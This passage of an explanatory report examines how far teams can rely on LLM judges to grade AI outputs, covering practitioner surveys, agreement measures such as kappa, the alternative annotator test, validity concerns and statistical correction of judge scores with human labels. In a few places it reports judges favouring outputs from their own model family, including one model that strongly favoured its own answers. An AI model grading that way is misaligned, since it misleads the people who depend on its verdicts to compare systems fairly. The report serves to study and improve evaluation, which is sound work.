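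| Study and dates | Run or funded by | Sample | Human review | LLM judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, July–October 2025 | Researchers at universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, with gifts from 13 companies | 31 agents in use or on trial | 74% | 52% | 39% |
| LangChain, November–December 2025 | LangChain | Organisations that evaluate their agents, from 1,340 responses | 60% | 53% | Not reported |
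| Van der Maden and colleagues, February–May 2025 | University researchers | 19 interviewees | 79% (review by experts) | 16% | Not reported |

The first survey received 306 responses, of which 86 concerned agents in use or on trial, but only 31 of those answered the question about evaluation. The percentages correspond to 23 teams using human review, 16 using a model as evaluator and 12 using both, so three-quarters of the teams with a judge also had people reviewing outputs. Even if the sample were random, the true share using human review could be anywhere from about 57% to 86% with so few answers, and the researchers recruited largely through Berkeley events and their own professional networks. LangChain's sample is also skewed, with 63% of responses from technology companies.

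These figures show which methods teams use, but not how much they rely on each one. A team that reads every output and a team that reads one in a hundred both count as using human review. A Microsoft survey with 332 responses, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, comes closer to measuring the balance. It found that manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and found that seven used an LLM judge to grade outputs while the agent was running. Every team with a judge also used human review. The judge scored each final response, and the system accepted those above a set threshold and sent the rest to experts. The experts also checked a random share of the accepted responses, such as 5%. One team without a judge used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent for each client using experts' feedback.

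*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents results from a newer survey of 1,048 people, conducted by the investment firm Amplify Partners with the software companies Notion and Vercel. Among respondents using agents, 65% let the agents write data with a person in the loop, while 25% gave them full autonomy (Notion, 2026). These figures concern permission to act, so they do not show how many teams check a judge's verdicts.

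### Stakes, volume and the kind of decision

One developer told van der Maden and colleagues that an evaluation strategy "has to be proportional to what is at stake". The stakes can differ greatly even for the same kind of output. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) contrast automatic summaries that inform medical decisions with book reviews on an online forum. They also give judge users a checklist of 45 questions, including what harm an incorrect result could do and what made the users stop refining the judge.

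Some practitioners use an LLM judge even when the stakes are high, and the stakes then determine how much human checking they keep. In the interview study, a developer of clinical software warned that one wrong word could negate an entire report, yet was one of only three interviewees who used an LLM judge. One of the 20 agent teams, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, combined a judge with expert review.

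Teams tend to rely more on a judge when they have more outputs to compare than people can review. One participant in the EvaluLLM study imagined testing five models with 20 configurations each and asking the judge which three of the 100 combinations were "worth looking at". Comparing every pair would take 4,950 judgements per article, far more than people could make. Relying heavily on the judge is fairly safe here because people still examine the three it picks. The main risk is that it rejects a good combination that nobody then reviews.

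When quality is subjective, some people use a judge to gather evidence and make the decision themselves. A researcher at an educational company found the judge most useful for pointing out specific strong and weak passages, and gave less weight to its numerical scores. A judge is harder to check when the task requires specialist knowledge. A developer can often tell whether a chatbot sounds rude, but may need a lawyer to tell whether its legal advice is right. The judge may lack that knowledge too, and the developer would have trouble noticing.

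Developers of coding agents can check whether code works by compiling it and running tests, so they don't need to rely on a judge for that. The insurance team has no such quick test, because errors show up later as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. This delay makes a judge's immediate verdict more attractive but also harder to validate.

How far to rely on a judge also depends on whether it is ranking systems or deciding single cases. Suppose 80% of chatbot A's answers are good and 70% of chatbot B's, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% on both. It will pass 84% of A's answers and 78.5% of B's. It understates the gap but picks the better chatbot, even though it is wrong about 12% of A's individual answers and 15.5% of B's. A team could reasonably use this judge to choose a chatbot but not to approve refunds.

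The ranking is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. If B comes from the judge's own model family and the judge's specificity on B's answers falls to 40%, the judge will pass 84.5% of those answers and rank B narrowly ahead, even though it is the worse chatbot. A team therefore needs some human labels for each system before relying on a ranking.

Even a reliable score is of little use if a team hasn't decided what to do with it. Of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One team used a judge to score whether its chatbot's answers were grounded in the documents it retrieved. When a team member asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, the best answer was that they would "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.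 If the team agreed on how to respond to scores before the first run, it would also know how accurate the judge needs to be, since a score that might stop a launch needs more checking than one that only prompts someone to read a few more answers.

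## How much agreement with people justifies relying on a judge?

A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time may be excellent or useless. To tell which, a team needs to know how much agreement chance alone would produce and how often people agree with one another on the same outputs. Even then, the judge and the people may be making the same mistakes.

### Raw agreement, kappa and correlation

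A judge that passes every answer can still have high raw agreement with human reviewers. If the reviewers pass 90 of 100 answers, for example, the judge agrees with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement that would result if the judge and the reviewers kept their own pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. Here the judge passes everything and the reviewers pass 90%, so by chance both would pass an answer 1 × 0.9 = 90% of the time, and both would fail it 0 × 0.1 = 0% of the time. Pₑ is therefore 0.9, the same as Pₒ, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

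The customer-service company's judge does better. It matched the reviewers on 88% of the 400 sampled answers. Agreement by chance would be (0.84 × 0.80) + (0.16 × 0.20) = 70.4%, so its kappa is 0.176 / 0.296 ≈ 0.59. On a widely used scale from 1977, this is "moderate" agreement, just below "substantial", which starts at 0.61.

These labels are only conventions, and kappa changes with the mix of good and bad outputs. If the chatbot improved until 99% of its answers were good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed at 95% and 60%, raw agreement would rise to about 95% but kappa would fall to 0.17. A team should therefore report sensitivity and specificity as well.

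*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) provides a real example of the pass-everything judge. The judge checked whether 105 responses described their subject faithfully and labelled all of them faithful. It agreed with the researchers on 102 but missed the three inaccurate ones, so its kappa was zero.

Raw agreement and kappa can rank the same results differently. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched the reference verdicts on 83.6% of comparisons in MT-Bench, the chatbot test from 2023, and on 81.2% in JudgeBench, but kappa was lower on MT-Bench (0.46) than on JudgeBench (0.61). The raw figures leave out ties, which may explain part of the reversal.

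Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, so a judge that scores every answer one point below the reviewers correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three people had also graded. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those had a kappa within or above the range the researchers considered human-like.

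A judge's scores can also be informative even if they rarely match people's. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the median expert rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of 1,600 summaries. A judge that always answered 5 would therefore match the experts 86% of the time, while Gemma 3 matched them on only 13% of summaries. But Gemma 3's unrounded scores had a modest rank correlation with the experts' ratings (0.25), whereas a constant score can't rank anything. Correlation may be enough for a team that only wants to rank systems, but a team with a pass mark needs the judge's scores to match people's.

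### Human agreement as the benchmark

People disagree with each other too, so 100% agreement is usually the wrong target. If two experienced reviewers agree on 75% of outputs, a judge that agrees with each of them on 73% matches them nearly as well as they match each other. On a task where reviewers almost never disagree, 90% agreement would be a poor result.

OpenAI used this benchmark for its automated grader. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task, without telling them which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the researchers also built a grader from GPT-5. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them. Agreement averaged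 65.7% between the automated grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

That five-point gap is bigger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. The automated grader therefore covered at most three-quarters of the distance from that baseline to human agreement. It also agreed with people less often on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own outputs. The averages leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not grade reliably. OpenAI calls the grader experimental and does not consider it a full substitute for experts.

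Google DeepMind reported much higher agreement for a judge that checks professional work against explicit criteria. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria that state the expected value or property, so that the judge does not have to solve the task. On 50 tasks, GPT-6 Luna agreed with experts on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8%, which the researchers attribute to the objective criteria. The judge still disagreed with an expert about 19 times as often as two experts did with each other. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most had passed.

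Other judges have come closer to the human benchmark. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested a judge that labels undesirable behaviour in chatbot responses. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) had two people check an automated grader's verdicts on a memory test for chatbots.

| Task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 65.7% | 70.8% |
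| Checking professional work against explicit criteria (Singh and colleagues) | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Labelling undesirable chatbot behaviour (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Grading answers in a memory test, random sample (*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*) | 92.9% and 90.6% | 92.7% |

A fair comparison sets the judge against one person at a time, because averages and majority votes cancel out some individual mistakes and are therefore easier to match. Suppose three reviewers and a judge each get 80% of pass-or-fail verdicts right, and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers agree with each other 68% of the time, but the judge agrees with the majority 74% of the time, although it is no more accurate than any of them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, warns against reading such a result as a judge outperforming people.

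A judge's scores can correlate with the average human score even when the human graders rarely agree exactly. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three graders with a background in German tax law gave identical scores to only 3 of 20 statements, yet the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graders' averages. Counting a match with any one expert as agreement can also inflate the agreement rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

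### The alternative annotator test

A human benchmark still leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. A judge passes if its labels are as good as those of another human annotator, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen outputs:

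1. Set one annotator aside, say Ana.
2. For each output, measure how closely Ana's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and do the same for the judge's label. With categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same one. With numerical scores, it depends on the size of the differences.
3. Calculate the share of outputs on which the judge matches the others at least as well as Ana does, and the share on which Ana matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
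4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's share, because her labels cost more. The judge wins if its own share is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana and the judge match the others equally well on 80 of 100 outputs, the judge is closer on 8, and Ana is closer on 12 (illustrative figures). Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 88% and Ana's is 92%. An ε of 0.2 lowers Ana's share to 72%, and the judge wins easily. An ε of 0.1 lowers it only to 82%, and the judge's six-point lead is too small to be statistically significant on 100 outputs.

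The choice of ε can therefore decide the result. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, which gives a judge the most leeway where human labels cost the most. This is reasonable if labour is the main expense, but tasks that need experts are often those where mistakes do the most harm. A team with such a task has good reason to choose a smaller ε.

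The basic test is also unreliable when labels are unbalanced. Suppose three experts agree on all 100 answers and rate 90 of them good. A judge that rates every answer good does worse than each expert on only ten answers, or 0.1 of the total. That is within the allowance of 0.2, so the judge passes the test without catching a single bad answer. The researchers offer an adjusted version for unbalanced data, which a company whose chatbot is usually right would need.

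They tried the test on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, climate articles, images of skin lesions and emotional support for queer young people. The judges were six models from 2024 or earlier, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With simple prompts, at least one model passed on eight datasets. With four examples added to the prompt, models also passed on a ninth, a set of machine-written summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the "over 80% agreement" figure from 2023. However, each MT-Bench annotator had labelled only about 80 comparisons, and a judge can fail the test because there are too few labels. Results also varied within datasets. On skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape.

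The original test requires the same annotators to label every output, which is often impractical with crowdworkers or busy experts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per output, replaces one with the judge's and measures how agreement among the three changes. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, for example, alpha with the judge included must be significantly above 0.56.

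Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). The figure rose to 47% when each judge used whichever prompt worked best, but this is probably optimistic, because trying several prompts on the same labels gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. With the best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

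Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the prompt. Every judge passed the restaurant review task, but none passed the tasks on persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. People agreed closely about loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best judge lowered alpha to 0.61. High human agreement on a task therefore doesn't mean that a judge will do it well.

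One dataset of photographs had known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that passing reflects accuracy, although naming an object in a photograph is much simpler than grading an open-ended answer. A pass means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

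### Agreement by task and criterion

Early studies found fairly weak agreement on expert tasks. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to questions in their fields. LLM judges preferred the same answer as the experts 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Guessing would give about 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.36 and 0.28. These results are for 2024 models, but agreement with experts still varies widely. The 2026 healthcare review found rates from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%.

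Agreement can vary just as much within a single subject. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three experts and several models rated the support on 21 dimensions from four frameworks. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences between scores more than small ones, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, with a median of 0.60. Between experts, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

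The researchers compared the judge with the median of the three experts' ratings, so the judge's slightly higher median doesn't show that it was better than an expert. The pattern across dimensions is more informative, because the judge tended to agree with experts where experts agreed with each other. The experts agreed well on things visible in the text, such as practical advice (0.77), and poorly on whether a response communicated an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29).

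Newer judges also agree with people more on some tasks than on others. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol matched graduate annotators on 90% to 93% of answers in a test of factual recall, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges voted on the safety of replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but it ranged from 0.34 on the criterion "Embellishes" to 0.97 on "No Referral". A developer who saw only the overall kappa could rely on the judges for "Embellishes", where their agreement with people was weak.

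In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists and three models compared the same answers. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but ranked the others differently. Average rank correlations with the specialists were 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.

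In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested an older judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on interpretations of interviews with teachers. Its ratings followed the broad trend of human ratings across five models but often diverged on single excerpts, especially when the meaning was not literal. The researchers recommend using such judges to screen out weak models, not to replace human judgement.

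### Does agreement show that a judge measures the right thing?

Agreement matters only if the human verdicts measure what the team wants to know. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, using measurement theory, which social scientists apply to abstract concepts such as democracy and which the paper applies to text quality. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it captures the intended concept. Agreement with people is evidence of only one kind of validity, convergent validity, and it assumes that the human measure is already valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that assumption because researchers often give annotators vague instructions and define the same criterion in different ways.

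Researchers often validate judges of summaries against SummEval, a collection of human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. One later study gave its judge a new definition of fluency and a three-point scale. Another had its judge score summaries one at a time, from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 100, and a third left fluency undefined. In all three studies, a correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings would not show that both measured the same thing.

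*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a failure of validity. The researchers wanted to count falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but their judge counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the error when the researchers scored them the same way, so a better model would not have fixed it. The error also affected some experimental conditions more than others, which biased the comparison between them.

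Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that their judgments are valid. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), one model had a mean kappa of 0.39 with other models but only 0.11 with experts when comparing different replies to hateful posts.

A more direct test changes the outputs and checks whether the verdicts change when they should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) did this with seven judges in four domains. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit preserved the relevant meaning, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered that meaning. They often noticed when a claim became broader but largely missed when it became more definite. A judge reviewing the customer-service chatbot could therefore miss a change from "you may be eligible for a refund" to "you will receive a refund".

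Many tasks have no answer key apart from human judgement. Nobody can look up whether a reply is kind, and a team without a judge would rely on the same reviewers anyway. Agreement with those reviewers can therefore justify replacing one of them with a judge, but it doesn't show that the reviewers are right. If reviewers and judge both reward confident answers, they can agree closely while approving answers that are confident but wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test based on human labels.

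A team can reduce the problem by replacing broad criteria with specific ones. "Is this answer helpful?" could become "Does it give the correct refund deadline?", which both the judge and the reviewers can check against the policy. Specific criteria are easier to agree on but may leave out something important, such as whether the customer could understand the answer. The team can also compare verdicts with what customers do later. If customers who receive "good" answers keep contacting the company about the same problem, high agreement between the judge and the reviewers is weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

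Documentation is another response. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni and colleagues, September 2026) groups its questions into five cards, covering the context, the evaluation criteria, prototyping, the judging pipeline and the evaluation of the judge. Users must state what they are trying to measure, whether it should be evaluated at all, how they validated their criteria and what those criteria miss. They also record the prompt, the model version and the date they used it, and say whether they report results without averaging them together.

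Completing the cards would have forced the team counting hallucinations to define a hallucination before choosing a prompt, and it gives outsiders a way to spot a mismatch, though it does not make a judge valid. Under the framework, a judge's match with a reference is only one aspect of validity, along with the consequences of using its scores. For example, a judge that marks down informal English could lead a company to choose a chatbot that serves some customers worse, even if the company's reviewers also mark it down.

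### When people have good reasons to disagree

People sometimes label data differently because their experience differs, not because someone has made an error. *LLJ Cards* cites research in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled data differently from people who were not. The chatbot from the previous section that struck a young Black woman as patronising is a similar case. A majority vote treats the minority's view as noise, and a judge trained to match the majority will do the same.

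The alternative annotator tests share this weakness unless a team adapts them. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two annotator groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per output from every group. If annotators' groups are unknown, a stricter version of the test also fails judges that raise the panel's agreement too much. Han and colleagues found four models that were more consistent with people than people were with each other, and noted that these models could be more reliable or could have an oversimplified view of the answers.

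A team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking its reviewers to discuss a sample of the outputs they disagreed on. If they soon settle on one answer, the cause was probably a mistake or a vague criterion, and clearer instructions should raise agreement. If they understand each other and still disagree, no single verdict can represent them all. The team could then report results by group, or use the judge for factual criteria and leave the contested ones to people.

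### The scope of an agreement figure

An agreement figure supports relying on one judge, for one task, on outputs like those in the sample. In the *LongMemEval* study, the automated grader agreed with the first human grader on 92.9% of a random sample but on only 86.6% of a larger set that included other groups of requests. Agreement between the two human graders also fell, from 92.7% to 85.8%, so the added requests were probably harder for both the people and the automated grader to judge. The source of the outputs matters too, since OpenAI's grader was weaker on the work of capable OpenAI models.

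Changing a judge's prompt can change how well it agrees with people, so a new prompt needs its own check. In Omar and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on between 60% and 80% of datasets, depending on the prompt. A new model version also needs its own check, even if the provider keeps the old name.

The company's 88% agreement and kappa of 0.59 therefore apply only to its current judge and prompt, giving pass-or-fail verdicts on answers like those in its log. Whether they are high enough depends partly on how well its reviewers agree with each other. If two reviewers have a kappa of 0.60, the judge agrees with a reviewer about as well as another reviewer would, and clearer criteria may help more than a better model. If their kappa is 0.90, the judge agrees with reviewers much less than they agree with each other.

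A judge that matches human performance may not be good enough for every use. This one passes 40% of bad answers. The company could use human labels to correct the overall scores, but it should not let the judge approve refunds unchecked. If the company's reviewers miss just as many errors, a single reviewer is not reliable enough to approve refunds either.

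## How can a few human labels correct a judge's scores?

The customer-service company's judge passed 84% of the 400 sampled answers, while the reviewers passed 80%. If the company reports the judge's pass rate for the whole log, it will probably overstate the chatbot's quality by about four percentage points. It can use the human labels to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error, then use those rates to correct the overall score, although the correction doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

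### Bias in the raw score

A judge's passes include good outputs that it passes rightly and bad outputs that it passes wrongly. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. Good outputs then contribute θq₁ to the judge's pass rate, and bad ones contribute (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Lee and colleagues add the two to get the score p that the judge will give on average:

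p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

For the company, this is (0.55 × 0.80) + 0.40 = 0.84.

With this judge, a chatbot that never gave a good answer would still score 40%, and each percentage point increase in good answers adds only 0.55 points to the score. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out when 89% of answers are good, so raw scores are too high below that point and too low above it. If a chatbot improved from 80% to 99% good answers, its score would rise only from 84% to 94%.

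Errors that cancel out can make a judge look more accurate than it is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge checked whether the titles that language models recommended were in a catalogue. It wrongly accepted 8 titles and wrongly rejected 16, but these 24 errors changed the overall rate by only four points.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives the corrected score:

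θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1) / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)

The hats mark estimates. The judge's pass rate p̂ comes from all the outputs it graded, while q̂₀ and q̂₁ come from the calibration set. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the company tries a new chatbot and the judge passes 73% of its answers (an illustrative figure). If the judge's error rates are unchanged, the corrected score is (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 60%. Subtracting the four-point error from the earlier sample would give 69%, which is nine points too high, because the judge's net error grows as bad answers become more common.

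The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a calibration set with a different mix of good and bad outputs from the test set, as long as the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, 50% of the test outputs were good, while the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed unbiased throughout, but three alternatives did not.

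The method also extends to judges that use several grades, but the team then needs to know how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when sorting 1,000 papers into six categories. It put about 312 papers in "weak accept", where only 250 belonged, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265. More categories require more labels, so a team may have to merge rare categories.

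### The cost in precision

The corrected score is uncertain because the team has only estimates of the judge's pass rate and error rates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

Var(θ̂) = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + θ̂² q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁] / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)²

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of θ̂.

The term with n reflects chance variation in the judge's pass rate over the n outputs it graded. The term with m₀ reflects uncertainty about specificity, which the team estimates from m₀ outputs that people labelled bad. The term with m₁ reflects uncertainty about sensitivity, which the team estimates from m₁ outputs that people labelled good. Dividing by (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)² magnifies this uncertainty. The quantity in brackets, Youden's J, is the difference between the judge's pass rates for good and bad outputs. It is 1 for a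 perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often.

Suppose 60% of a system's outputs are good. A judge grades 2,000 of them, and people label another 200, of which 80 are bad and 120 good. (These figures are illustrative, though Lee and colleagues use the weak judge's error rates in their simulations.)

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw score | Estimate with 95% interval |
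|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak judge, corrected** | 90% | 70% | 66% | 60% ± 9.3 points |
| **Strong judge, corrected** | 95% | 95% | 59% | 60% ± 4.1 points |
| **200 human labels alone** | – | – | – | 60% ± 6.8 points |

The strong judge makes the estimate more precise, but using the weak judge this way makes it less precise than using no judge. Having the weak judge grade more outputs would barely help, because about 86% of the variance comes from the human labels. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the interval would still be ±8.6 points.

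Treating the weak judge's 2,000 verdicts as correct would be worse, because the team would report 66% ± 2.1 points, an interval that excludes the true pass rate. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of this judge, intervals from raw scores almost never contained the true pass rate, except when that rate took one of a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The researchers adjust the formula slightly for small samples, mainly by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate. With these adjustments, the interval in the example runs from 50.4% to 69.3%.

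The correction can fail completely when a calibration set contains very few outputs of one kind. In one part of the catalogue study, people found only three titles that were not in the catalogue, so the estimate of specificity was based on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### When the judge improves on human labels alone

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same human labels alone. They assume that the judge can grade unlimited outputs and that the calibration set is large. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85.4% for the judge to help at all. When both are 90%, the judge helps if between 17% and 83% of outputs are good. When both are 95%, it helps if between 6% and 94% are. These ranges centre on 50%, where estimates from human labels alone are least precise.

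The customer-service company's judge, with a specificity of 60%, does not help at any pass rate. If the company used its 400 labels to correct the judge's score on the other 9,600 answers, the interval would be about ±5.4 points, which is wider than the ±3.9 from the labels alone.

Lee and colleagues also applied this framework to seven real judges, using public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early open model, none of the seven improved on human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. The much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini did improve on them on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, so a judge's usefulness depends on the task as well as the judge. Chatbot Arena is also a hard test because every disagreement with a voter counts as the judge's error, even where another voter might have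 agreed with the judge.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) found a similar pattern for statistical tests that allow for a judge's error rates. When the judge was reliable, these tests were much less likely to miss a real effect than tests using human labels alone. But they did no better than an idealised version given the exact error rates.

### Choosing which outputs to label

A team can make the interval narrower by choosing how many good and bad outputs to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then dividing the full budget according to

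m₀ ≈ m₁ × (1/p̂ − 1) × √[(1 − q̂₀)/(1 − q̂₁)]

This method assigns more labels to bad outputs when the judge's pass rate is low or when the judge makes most of its errors on bad outputs. For the weak judge in the example, it assigns 94 labels to bad outputs and 106 to good ones, which narrows the interval only from ±9.3 to ±9.1 points. The gain is larger when one kind of output dominates. If only 10% of outputs were good, an equal split would give ±14.0 points, while this method's split of 151 bad and 49 good would give ±11.6.

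A team doesn't know which outputs are bad until someone has labelled them. Labelling more of the outputs that the judge failed, to find more bad ones, distorts the error rates. If the company labelled 200 answers that the judge passed and 200 that it failed, instead of 400 random answers, the judge's specificity would appear to be about 89% instead of 60%, and its sensitivity 78% instead of 95%. The company would have to weight the answers to correct this, or find outputs that people had already labelled for another purpose.

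### The Chatbot Arena test

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data by estimating how often each of six older chatbots won its comparisons in Chatbot Arena. They used 10% of the human votes as a calibration set, had GPT-4.1 mini judge the remaining comparisons, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The judge's raw scores were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

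The researchers then checked how often three other judges put all six chatbots in the right order:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Correct order, raw scores | Correct order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With few labels, the correction made GPT-4.1's ranking of the chatbots worse. Its raw scores already ranked them well, and the uncertain error rates added noise. Some of the chatbots' true win rates were only about six points apart, so modest noise could swap their order.

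The same trade-off applies to the strong judge in the earlier example. Its raw score is only one point too low, so its typical error is about 1.5 points once chance variation is included. Correction would raise that error to 2.1 points. But if 90% of outputs were good, the raw score would be four points too low. The team cannot tell from the raw score alone which situation it is in.

### Sharing one calibration set between systems

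The correction can handle different pass rates, so a team can save money by labeling only one system's outputs and reusing the judge's error rates for every other system. But this can turn a small bias into a large false difference between systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that systems A and B both produce 50% good outputs and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% on each. Its specificity is 70% on A's outputs but only 60% on B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are better written. The judge therefore passes 60% of A's outputs and 65% of B's. If the team corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets the right figure of 50%, but B gets (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 58.3%, so the false gap between them grows from 5 points to more than 8.

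This happens because the shared correction divides the difference between raw scores by Youden's J, here 0.6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that every method that shares calibration has the same problem. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two systems. In one simulation, the judge had a J of 0.3 on one system and up to 0.6 on the other. When the gap was largest, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores.

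Fiedler, who works at the job-search company Indeed, then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true labels. One-third of the questions were used for calibration, and the shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers. The figures below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

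| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw scores | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
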